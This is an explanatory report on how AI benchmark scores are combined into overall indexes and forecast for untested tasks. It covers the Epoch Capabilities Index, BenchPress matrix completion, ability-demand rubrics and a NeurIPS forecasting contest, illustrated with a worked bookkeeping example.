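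A rough version of Haberman's test also supports keeping separate columns. If all twelve benchmarks were equally reliable and every pair correlated at the observed average of 0.79, each benchmark would have added value with a reliability above about 0.89. Many probably reach that level in a group that mixes weak and strong models, though fewer would among the top three. Zhu likewise concludes that leaderboards should keep the separate columns, and that buyers should compare models released at around the same time.

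Zhu recommends that anyone who builds a new benchmark run both tests and publish the results. A benchmark that passes both adds a new capability to the set. One that passes only the predictive test shares some structure with the others that a single average misses. One that passes neither is, in Zhu's view, measuring general progress again. That last conclusion is too strong for a benchmark of something entirely new, which could fail the predictive test because no combination of existing scores would predict it well. Zhu recognises this and says such a benchmark needs to be checked against a result from outside the set.

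### Tasks outside the set of benchmarks

Haberman's test shows whether a coding score is a good guide to coding, but the company with the month-end accounts wants a guide to bookkeeping. Haberman (2008), in *Subscores and Validity*, gives an upper limit on how much a part score can add to the total when predicting an outside result. The limit is the reliability of what remains of the part score after subtracting what the total predicts. With four equal parts of reliability r and true correlation c, it works out as

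r(1 − c) / (1 − rc).

For parts with a reliability of 0.80, the limit is 0.17 when the correlation is 0.95 and 0.62 when it is 0.60. At a correlation of 0.95, adding the coding score to the total could explain at most another 17% of the variance in bookkeeping results. The limit depends only on the benchmark scores, so it is the same for bookkeeping, law or chess. It can therefore rule out a large benefit but can't show that there is any benefit.

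Zhu's predictive test is closer to the company's problem because it estimates scores that the method has not seen. But it hides a benchmark's scores for only a fifth of the models at a time, and the regression is fitted to the other models' scores, which show how that benchmark relates to the rest. Matrix completion, which fills gaps in a table of agents and tasks, ordinarily needs some results for each task too. If no agent has a score for reconciling accounts, there is no data to show whether coding, search or planning should get the most weight.

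## What an overall score keeps and what it hides

Anyone who publishes an overall score has to weight coding, search and planning somehow, though nobody knows which weights would best predict bookkeeping performance. The simplest choice is the mean, which for the invented agent is (78 + 64 + 71) / 3 = 71. A weighted index gives some tests more influence than others. A fitted scale uses a statistical model to estimate one capability number for each agent.

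A plain mean gives every test equal weight, but the tests on which agents differ most mostly determine the ranking. If coding scores run from 30% to 80% and planning scores only from 68% to 72%, the ranking depends almost entirely on coding. A mean is also fair only if every agent takes the same tests, because an agent that skips the hardest one gets a higher mean without being any better.

Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, published by Artificial Analysis, combines nine tests and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. One of the tests, AA-Briefcase, sets agents tasks from multi-week office projects. It reports Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, and have no maximum. To fit them into the index, the company calculates (Elo − 500) / 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. AA-Briefcase has a weight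 of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. The rescaling acts as a second, less visible weight, because dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead add 1.5 points.

### A common scale from different tests

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a fitted scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

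score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

C_m is the capability of model m, which is the same on every benchmark. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty would score 73% with a slope of 1 and 95% with a slope of 3. Desai and colleagues used a similar formula for single answers, but this one applies to whole benchmark scores and adds the slope.

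A small example shows how models that took different tests end up on one scale. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and we set the difficulty of the easier one to 0.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Mean of tests taken | Fitted capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | not taken | 88% | 2 |
| Model Y | 95% | 27% | 61% | 3 |
| Model Z | not taken | 50% | 50% | 4 |

On the easy test, the formula converts model X's 88% into a capability of 2 and model Y's 95% into 3. Y scored 27% on the hard test, which is the score the formula gives a model one unit below a test's difficulty, so the hard test has a difficulty of 4. Model Z scored 50% there, so its capability is also 4. Z is therefore two units ahead of X on this scale, although they never took the same test, and the formula predicts that X would score only 12% on the hard one. Ranking the three models by their plain mean scores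 gives the opposite order. The comparison depends on Y, because the two tests can't be placed on the same scale without a model that took both.

Real data contain many such links. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and they left out models with three or fewer scores. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and only differences between values are meaningful. The size of a unit is also arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

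*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra alongside it at the top. Small gaps between leading models mean little. In Epoch AI's figures through August, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7). Scores can also shift slightly when Epoch refits the scale, even for models with no new results.

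A fitted scale has weights too, but they come from the data. Scores near 0% or 100% barely affect a model's value, because even a large difference in capability changes them very little. The tests that affect it most are those where the model scores near the middle and scores rise steeply with capability. This weighting makes sense for locating a model on the scale, but it means occasional failures on easy tests hardly count.

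### What the index leaves out

Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a single number can represent what a model can do, though they write that it cannot do so fully. The assumption works fairly well, with the fitted values explaining an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google concentrate on different abilities.

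In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns across much the same data using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variance. The first component captured about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive, so it is close to an overall score. The second had positive weights for tests of office work, computer use and a factory-building game, and negative weights for tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

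The second component was only borderline significant by parallel analysis, and Burnham had filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have strengthened the patterns in the known scores. The component still matters to a company choosing an agent, because it separates tests of agentic work from tests of vision and mathematics. Two models with the same ECI could differ on the tasks the company wants done. Burnham also sees the component as slight evidence that transfer is limited, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

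Epoch now publishes separate ECI values for software engineering and mathematics. A model's value in a field is the general ECI at which a typical model would get the same results in that field. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Astra's mathematics value was 170. Someone who chose a model for programming by the general index alone would have picked the one with the lower software score, though both gaps are small compared with the usual margins of error.

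Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. Ho and colleagues warn that the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that outside sources often tested different models in different harnesses. The ECI can be too high for models whose developers trained for particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

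### A weak part behind a good average

Suppose two agents have the following success rates on the three steps of a task: finding the relevant documents, working out the correction, and entering it in the ledger.

| | Finding | Working out | Entering | Mean | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 24% |
| Agent B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% |

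The agents have the same mean, but B completes the whole task considerably more often. Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps succeed independently. In practice, steps are often related, because a confusing set of accounts makes all of them harder. If each agent's failures never overlapped, each agent would complete only 10% of the tasks. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, B would complete 70% and A would complete 30%, which is A's maximum because its weakest step succeeds only 30% of the time.

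The right way to combine scores depends on how the task combines the abilities. If a task requires every step and the steps are independent, equal success rates give the best chance of completing it for a given mean. If any one ability is enough, uneven rates with the same mean do better, and agent A would succeed 99.3% of the time and B 97.3%. If each job requires one particular ability, and all three come up equally often, both agents succeed 70% of the time and the mean is the right summary.

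The same problem can occur inside a single benchmark. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony to show whether a benchmark's average represents its parts. They group questions by how similarly a model responds to them, then measure the model's accuracy a_i in each of k groups. With w_i as a group's share of the questions and μ as the overall average, they calculate

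K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ) / b)²), p_i = w_i K_i / Σ w_j K_j,

Harmony = −(Σ p_i log p_i) / log k.

A group whose accuracy is far from the average gets a small K_i and therefore a small share p_i. The constant b sets how far from the average a group must be for its K_i to be small, and it depends on how much the group accuracies typically vary. Harmony is 1 when all groups have the same size and accuracy, and it falls as the shares become less equal. If the three steps above were groups of equal size in a benchmark, agent B would have a Harmony of 1 and agent A about 0.63.

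Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured Harmony on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models. They then removed questions that were too similar to others, and removed more from benchmarks with low Harmony. Average accuracy hardly changed on high-Harmony benchmarks such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It changed substantially, and often significantly, on PubMedQA, a low-Harmony benchmark about medical research. The procedure itself makes this difference somewhat more likely, because removing more questions lets the average change more.

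Harmony can flag a misleading average, but it doesn't identify the cause. Agent A's harmony would still be 0.63 if its weak score were 0.6 instead of 0.3, so harmony may not reflect how bad the weak score is. A benchmark with 80% of its questions in one group and 10% in each of two others would have a harmony of only 0.58, even if a model were equally accurate in all three and the average was therefore accurate for each group. The separate accuracies and group sizes are more informative when they are available. Harmony is more useful for screening many benchmarks at once.

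### Right once and right every time

An average over attempts can hide unreliability, just as an average over skills can. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four, each built from one original question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

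Repetition alone would produce much of this drop. An agent that answers correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 0.97^4 = 89% of the time. The results therefore do not necessarily mean that the variants make the best models more error-prone.

The choice of measure matters much more among weaker models. Kelly and colleagues plotted results for 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When one success in four attempts was enough, all 12 scored between 98.5% and 100%. When they had to succeed every time, they scored between 18.6% and 92.4%. A leaderboard based on the first measure would show a near tie between models that differ widely in reliability.

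Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols. An overall score of 97% could therefore hide a serious weakness for an agent that works from scanned invoices. *Humanity's First Exam* reports that people make mistakes too, with individuals answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. That figure is somewhat inflated because the team kept only questions that at least three of four people had answered correctly.

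### How weights reverse a ranking

Suppose agent C scores 80 for coding and 60 for search, while agent D scores 68 and 74. With equal weights, D leads by 71 to 70. If coding gets 60% of the weight, C leads by 72 to 70.4. In general, with weight w on coding, C's lead is

12w − 14(1 − w) = 26w − 14,

which is positive when w is above about 0.54. Such a reversal is possible whenever each agent is ahead on at least one test. If one agent is ahead on all of them, no set of positive weights can put it behind.

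This happened to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On September 3, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of the index. The models had not changed, but Astra was now four points above Sol and second only to Claude Fable 5.1, while Meta ranked third among developers.

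The new version added AA-Briefcase, on which Astra had gained about 80 Elo points over Sol, and GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents, which Astra led. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models were scoring close to the maximum. It also gave more weight to tests with private questions and revised some of the grading, so the change in tests may explain only part of the new order. Artificial Analysis had general reasons for these changes, including making the index harder to game, but it had already published Astra's AA-Briefcase gain when it added that test. Testers can avoid doubts about such decisions by announcing new weights before they know which models will benefit.

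Changes like these also make scores from different versions hard to compare. In the June list of weights from Artificial Analysis (2026), GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, had the largest weight at 20%. Version 5.0.1 leaves out that test and four others that made up another 34%. A score of 61 in June would therefore measure something quite different from a score of 61 now.

Fitted scales have the same problem, because someone still chooses the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their method, even though the questions and answers would stay the same. The two indexes also ranked the leading models differently in September. Fable 5.1 was five points ahead of Astra on the Intelligence Index the day before that index was revised, while Astra was two points ahead on the ECI. Both rankings could be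 right, since the indexes combine different tests in different ways.

### When one number is enough

A single number works well for following progress over several years. Models outgrow most benchmarks within a few years or even months, but a fitted scale can connect old tests to new ones. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. No single benchmark in wide use covers such a long range. The method is less reliable for detecting a sudden acceleration. When Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

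An overall score is also good enough for shortlisting models from a wide field. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI, so most reasonable indexes will separate strong models from weak ones similarly. The choice of index matters far more when comparing the top few models.

If a buyer has many separate jobs in known proportions, and an agent's scores carry over to those jobs, the average of the scores weighted by those proportions is the agent's expected success rate. A firm whose work is 70% coding and 30% search can calculate this average from published scores rather than rely on the weights in a published index.

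None of this shows a buyer whether the best agent is good enough. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The company with the month-end accounts could use an overall score to choose three or four candidates. It would then need a minimum success rate for each step of the reconciliation, because an agent that finds every discrepancy but enters most corrections wrongly is no use.

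## Predicting scores on tasks that were never run

Estimating some results would save some of the time and money needed to test every shortlisted agent on every task. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes the case where a model has no results on the target task. The estimate must then rely on the model's results on other tasks and on other models' results on the target task.

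The program BenchPress combines both kinds of result to estimate missing scores in a table. A second method rates each task's demands and each model's ability to meet them, so in principle it can predict results on a task that no model has been tested on.

### Filling the gaps in a table

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They merged near-duplicates, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, 26 of which test agents and tool use. Of the table's cells, 23.3% had a score. BenchPress estimates the missing scores in four steps.

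First, it converts each percentage score s to

x = log(s / (100 − s)).

This stretches the two ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to x, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The second step subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that all the benchmarks are on a common scale.

In the third step, the program looks for a few numbers per model and per benchmark that reproduce the known scores. Its estimate for model m on benchmark b is

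x̂ = a_m + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2.

Here a_m is the model's average standardised score, the two u values are its levels on two factors, and the two v values are the benchmark's loadings on those factors. (The published formula also has terms for the overall and benchmark averages, but these are zero after the second step.) The program starts with random values. It holds the benchmarks' values fixed while it finds the best-fitting values for the models, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the estimates settle. A penalty on large values makes the program less likely to fit noise. The last step converts the estimates back to percentages.

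Suppose a model is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, with factor levels of 0.5 and −0.4, and a benchmark has loadings of 0.2 and 0.75 on those factors. The correction is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.2, so the model's estimated result on the benchmark is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the benchmark's converted scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimated converted score is x = 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, which corresponds to 73%.

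Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because a related method predicted hidden scores best with two. In small blocks of the table with no missing scores, two components also explained at least 91% of the variance, but one of these blocks had only six models, too few to reveal many separate abilities. In the completed table, the first factor is general strength. The second has coding and long documents at one end and agentic search and competition mathematics at the other. The paper describes a model's scores as largely determined by two numbers, but BenchPress uses three per model: the two factor levels and a_m.

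### How accurate the estimates are

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the program BenchPress estimated the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. Some of its errors were much larger. Its 90% intervals were about 27 points wide, so an estimate of 60% would have a range of roughly 46% to 74%. An actual test of 25 to 40 questions would have a similar error for an agent whose true score is 78%.

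Part of the error comes from the table, which mixes scores from developers and outside testers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a different harness can shift a score by more than five points. BenchPress therefore estimates the score that would be publicly reported, which may differ from the score in a careful new test.

The method also works on other collections of scores, although its advantage varies. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. On scores from the HELM leaderboard, the median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 when each benchmark's median was used as the estimate.

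Estimates this accurate are often enough to compare two models. BenchPress ordered 84% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points. In some of these pairs, one score was already known.

The team then searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest. The best set was GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, a rating from Codeforces programming contests, and ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles. Predicting from these five gave a median error of 3.9 points over the whole table, and a cheaper set gave 4.55. Both figures somewhat understate the error, because the team counted the known scores as estimates with no error and chose the benchmarks using the same table on which it measured the error. None of the five tests an agent using tools, and the error on agent benchmarks alone could be larger than the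 overall figure.

### Newly released models

In practice, a user would want to predict scores for a model newer than any in the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated this for 27 models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to earlier models, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The table gives median errors in points, with separate columns for the three models that had more than 60 scores.

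| Scores revealed | All 27 models | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

The 2.6 in the last row is too low, because revealed scores again count as errors of zero. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so revealing ten made almost half of its errors zero and brought its median error down to 0.5. For the three models with many scores, the ten revealed scores are at most about 15% of the total, so their errors of 4 to 6 points are a better guide. The team also left out scores that the program could not estimate, presumably including those on benchmarks that no earlier model had taken.

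Scores on a benchmark are harder to predict if they vary widely between models, if few models have taken it, or if no other benchmark correlates strongly with it. Removing all the benchmarks in the same category made no detectable difference to the predictions, so benchmarks with a similar pattern of scores help, whatever their subject. A model's scores are harder to predict if few of them are known or if no other model in the table closely resembles it. Errors were also larger for weaker models and those without step-by-step reasoning.

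Similar patterns can arise by chance in a small sample. Scores on GDPval, the test of professional work, have a correlation of 0.99 with scores on WideSearch, a test of search agents. But only five models had taken both tests, all near the frontier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the correlation does not mean skill at one predicts skill at the other.

The main difference between BenchPress and its best-known predecessor, observational scaling laws, is that BenchPress doesn't need a nearly complete table of scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed the earlier method in 2024. It condenses scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks into a few capability values, then fits a separate curve from those values to each target. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied it to the eight best-covered benchmarks in their table and filled in the missing values, its median error was 5.9 points.

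### Rating what a task demands

The table method uses a benchmark's scores but not the content of its questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates how much each question demands of several general abilities, and estimates each model's level on the same scales. According to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses it, this approach has 18 rubrics, or written definitions of the levels, for abilities such as logical reasoning, modelling other minds, and knowledge of applied science. GPT-4o uses the rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 on every scale.

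*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares the idea to high jumping. Someone who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict the result at any height. Knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past jumps is much less useful without the heights. Similarly, suppose spotting the missing £50 bank fee takes level 2 quantitative reasoning and level 3 accounting knowledge. An agent that can handle level 4 reasoning but only level 2 accounting would probably miss the fee, even if its average score were high.

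The rubrics define their levels independently of any group of models, so a tester can rate a new question before any model has answered it. In most statistical models of tests, by contrast, a question's difficulty depends on who took it. *General Scales* trains a program, called an assessor, to turn these ratings into a probability of success on each question. One extra rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. The paper reports high predictive power for familiar kinds of question and for new tasks and benchmarks.

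*Scales++* uses the ratings to choose a small, informative part of a benchmark without needing earlier models' results. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, this reduced the cost of testing 18-fold, with a mean error of 2.9%. This is easier than forecasting a task that nobody has run, because the model still answers some of the benchmark's questions.

### Thirty-five abilities in mathematics

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses narrower abilities and simpler ratings. It divides mathematics into 35 abilities, some of which are areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and others kinds of thinking, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model marks which abilities each question requires, and experts check a tenth of its work. For each required ability, a small neural network compares the tested model's level with the question's difficulty, then combines the results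 into a chance of success. The network's design ensures that a higher level of ability never lowers that chance.

The team fitted this to 41 models and three mathematics benchmarks, then predicted answers it had hidden. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The estimated abilities were also fairly stable across benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten questions in every benchmark, 14 had correlations above 0.5 between every pair. Estimates for abilities with fewer than ten questions were unstable.

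This is good evidence that such profiles carry over from one mathematics test to another, but all three tests cover mathematics. It is also unclear how much the 35 separate abilities contribute. Zhang and colleagues report that their predictions substantially exceed trivial baselines, but a model with a single general ability would be a more demanding comparison. On other benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge predicted answers hardly better than a single ability did.

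### From benchmark questions to office work

Prunty and colleagues tried to extend demand ratings to jobs. They wrote rubrics for 18 abilities and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash use them to rate almost 20,000 questions from 22 benchmarks. The two models' ratings differed so much for attention and for remembering to do things later that the team dropped both scales. The team then merged the other 16 into eight, because questions that were demanding on one scale were often demanding on several.

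Write c_k for an agent's level on ability k and D_k for the level that a question demands. The margin is m_k = c_k − D_k. For a question that requires K abilities, the chance of success is σ(z), with

z = α − log( (1/K) Σ e^(−m_k) ),

where σ is the S-shaped function used for the Epoch Capabilities Index and α is a constant. The formula lies between two simpler rules. Suppose α is 0 and an agent exceeds one demand by 2 but falls short of another by 2. If strengths fully made up for weaknesses, the margins would cancel out and the agent would succeed 50% of the time. If only the weakest ability counted, it would succeed 12% of the time. This formula gives 21%, so a strength helps a little but can't fully compensate for a weakness.

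Prunty and colleagues checked the method by simulating 20 agents with known abilities and trying to recover those abilities from the agents' answers. The estimates correlated with the true levels at 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the ability. The same formula generated the answers and estimated the abilities, so this result shows only that the estimates are sound if real agents follow the formula. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether real agents do.

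The researchers then profiled six models from Google and OpenAI, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six did well on factual memory, language and social understanding, and poorly on planning and on reasoning about objects. Separately, 410 employees in six fields chose the five most important activities in their jobs and divided 100 points among the abilities that each activity required. The researchers combined the two sets of results into a suitability score, an average of a model's ability levels weighted by those points.

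Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, and the order of the other models changed little. The employees had weighted capabilities similarly for most activities, with planning, memory and language almost always near the top. So for choosing among these six models, the detailed job profiles added little to a ranking by general strength.

The suitability scores also can't show whether an agent is good enough for a job. Employees rated how important each ability was, but not what level the work demands, and Prunty and colleagues say the scores are comparisons rather than probabilities of success. The questions were mostly text, and the models answered them without the tools and memory a working agent would have. The team has not yet compared the scores with results from deployments.

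### A new kind of benchmark

Forecasts are most useful when there is the least information, as with a new kind of benchmark. But BenchPress can't predict scores on a benchmark until some models have been run on it. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos increased the number of known scores for a benchmark from 5 to 20, the median error fell from 5.8 to 4.7 points, and the typical 80% interval narrowed from 32 to 23 points. With no known scores, the program has no mean, standard deviation or factor loadings for the benchmark, so it can't make an estimate. Zhu's test on hidden benchmarks also relied on other models' scores.

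Demand ratings avoid this problem because a tester needs only the questions, but they can still leave out something that matters. For example, none of the abilities that Prunty and colleagues measured covers how well an agent operates a particular accounting package, and Lee's experiments showed that an agent can fail at this even when it has the right answer.

A third way to forecast scores is to ask a language model, which may have read about the system and the benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to estimate hidden scores from those of five similar models. When it saw the real names of the models and benchmarks, its median error was 3.5 points, lower than BenchPress's. When they replaced the names with labels, the error rose to 4.7 points. Knowing the names helped, perhaps partly because GPT-5.5 remembered some of the results.

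Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, a few facts about it and some sample questions from a benchmark, and asked what share of the questions the system would answer correctly. On seven benchmarks, the estimates explained 50% to 89% of the true differences between systems. But all the systems and benchmarks dated from before June 2026, when the model's training data ends.

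On eight benchmarks released after that date, and without sample questions, Claude correctly ordered only two percentage points more pairs of systems than a rule that ranks newer systems higher (90% interval −1 to +6). Because these benchmarks were both new and presented without sample questions, the lack of questions may explain part of the weaker result. Still, the result is a reason not to treat success on well-known benchmarks as evidence of an ability to forecast scores on new ones.

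Shan and colleagues also found that language models predict differences between systems much better than differences between questions. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. Demand ratings also depend on how a language model interprets each question. Detailed rubrics may make these ratings more accurate than a single difficulty rating, but testers should check them against real results.

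### A model better than all earlier ones

Both methods also have trouble with a model stronger than any in the data. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every score in its column of the table would have been below 1%. Nobody could have predicted from those scores how well GPT-6 Astra would do six months later.

Such forecasts are very sensitive to small changes in the scores they are based on. Suppose scores follow the S-shaped curve of the Epoch index, and that models with capabilities of 0 and 1 score 1% and 2% on a hard test. The curve through these points predicts that a model with a capability of 5 will score 25%. If the second model had scored 3% instead, the prediction would be 73%. A one-point difference, which could easily be chance, changes the forecast by 48 points.

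Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that scores for the newest third of their models were easier to predict from the middle third than from the oldest. They cite *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, a 2025 paper by Guanhua Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, which similarly concluded that predictions are reliable only when the new model performs similarly to those used to fit the method. BenchPress estimated scores more accurately for high-scoring models than for low-scoring ones, but the table also included strong models of a similar age to most of the high-scoring ones.

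Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider observational scaling laws more suitable for a model that is ahead of all the others, because the curves from these laws can extend beyond existing scores. But as in the example above, any such curve helps only if earlier models have already scored high enough to show its slope.

In Prunty and colleagues' collection, no question was rated level 5 on any of the eight merged demand scales, and few were rated level 4. Results on those questions can't distinguish a model that just manages level 4 from one that would also manage level 5. A tester would need harder questions to forecast how such a model would do at harder work.

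### A model trained for the known tests

The list of the five benchmarks most informative for BenchPress is now public. Suppose a developer trains a model on close imitations of them, and it gains ten points on each but doesn't improve elsewhere. BenchPress would raise its estimates for most other benchmarks, as if the model had improved generally. The transfer experiments suggest that these estimates could be seriously wrong, because agents usually gained far less outside the environment they trained in.

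Most developers already train for well-known benchmarks to some extent, and the table reflects the usual amount. Estimates go wrong when one model has had much more of this training than the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research linking their second factor to how much a model has been trained on the kind of task being tested. If that link holds, part of a model's apparent coding ability may come from preparation for the tests.

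Ability profiles have the same weakness. A model trained on a type of question may answer it correctly without the ability listed in the rubric as required, and the profile will then overestimate that ability. Prunty and colleagues raise this concern about psychological tests, which often appear in models' training data.

One safeguard is to test the model on something its developer is unlikely to have prepared for and compare the result with the forecast. A score far below the forecast would suggest that the known scores are inflated. But with intervals 27 points wide, a single benchmark would reveal only a shortfall of more than about 13 points, so detecting a smaller one would take several unfamiliar tests.

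### The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition

A contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tests forecasting methods on benchmarks that the contestants have not seen. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, by AIMS, the Stanford University lab that runs the contest, sets out the rules. A contestant's program receives the text of a question and a description of an AI system, including its name, release date and harness, and must estimate the probability that the system answered correctly. The same model in two harnesses counts as two systems.

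The organisers randomly divided a collection of benchmarks into a public pool for developing the programs and a private pool for testing them. For each system and private benchmark, they set aside half of the questions for scoring. The program gets the system's results on 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and then 31 questions from the other half, and it makes new forecasts at each stage.

The measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A program that knew a system's success rate was 78%, but nothing about which questions it would get right, would score 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.17. To do better, it must tell easy questions from hard ones. The final result is

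0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁,

where B₃, for example, is the Brier score after three known results. Half of the weight falls on forecasts made with three results or fewer.

This is a demanding test of forecasts from little evidence, but it doesn't fully test forecasts about new kinds of task. Because AIMS assigned the benchmarks at random, the private ones should broadly resemble the public ones. Some private benchmarks may also be old enough that a language model's training data included information about them, even though the contestants don't know which ones they are.

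Entries closed on 20 November, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*, and the final rankings do not appear to be public yet. Shan and colleagues entered the contest and have published their trial scores. Before seeing any results, their program uses Claude's estimate of the system's accuracy, moved a quarter of the way towards 50%. It then treats that estimate, m, as if it were worth four answers. After n known results, k of them correct, the predicted accuracy is

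(k + 4m) / (n + 4).

The full program also adjusts for the individual question. In five trial runs without Claude's ratings of question difficulty, the average Brier score before the first result was 0.199, while a 50% guess would score 0.250. The forecasts beat that guess for 33 of 39 system-benchmark pairs. The benefit over a whole run is less certain. The final version, which included the difficulty ratings, scored between 0.130 and 0.181 in three trial runs, while an earlier version without either kind of estimate from Claude scored between 0.158 and 0.170. Each run used different systems, so these ranges don't show which version is better.

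The company with the month-end accounts could use the same formula. If a language model estimated that an agent would get 80% of reconciliations right, m would be 72.5%. If the agent then got only three of seven past reconciliations right, its predicted accuracy would fall to (3 + 4 × 0.725) / 11, or 54%. In simulations by Shan and colleagues, starting the program from Claude's estimate instead of 50% made almost no difference after about seven answers. A company that could test agents on 30 past reconciliations would therefore gain little from such a forecast, except when deciding which agents to test first.

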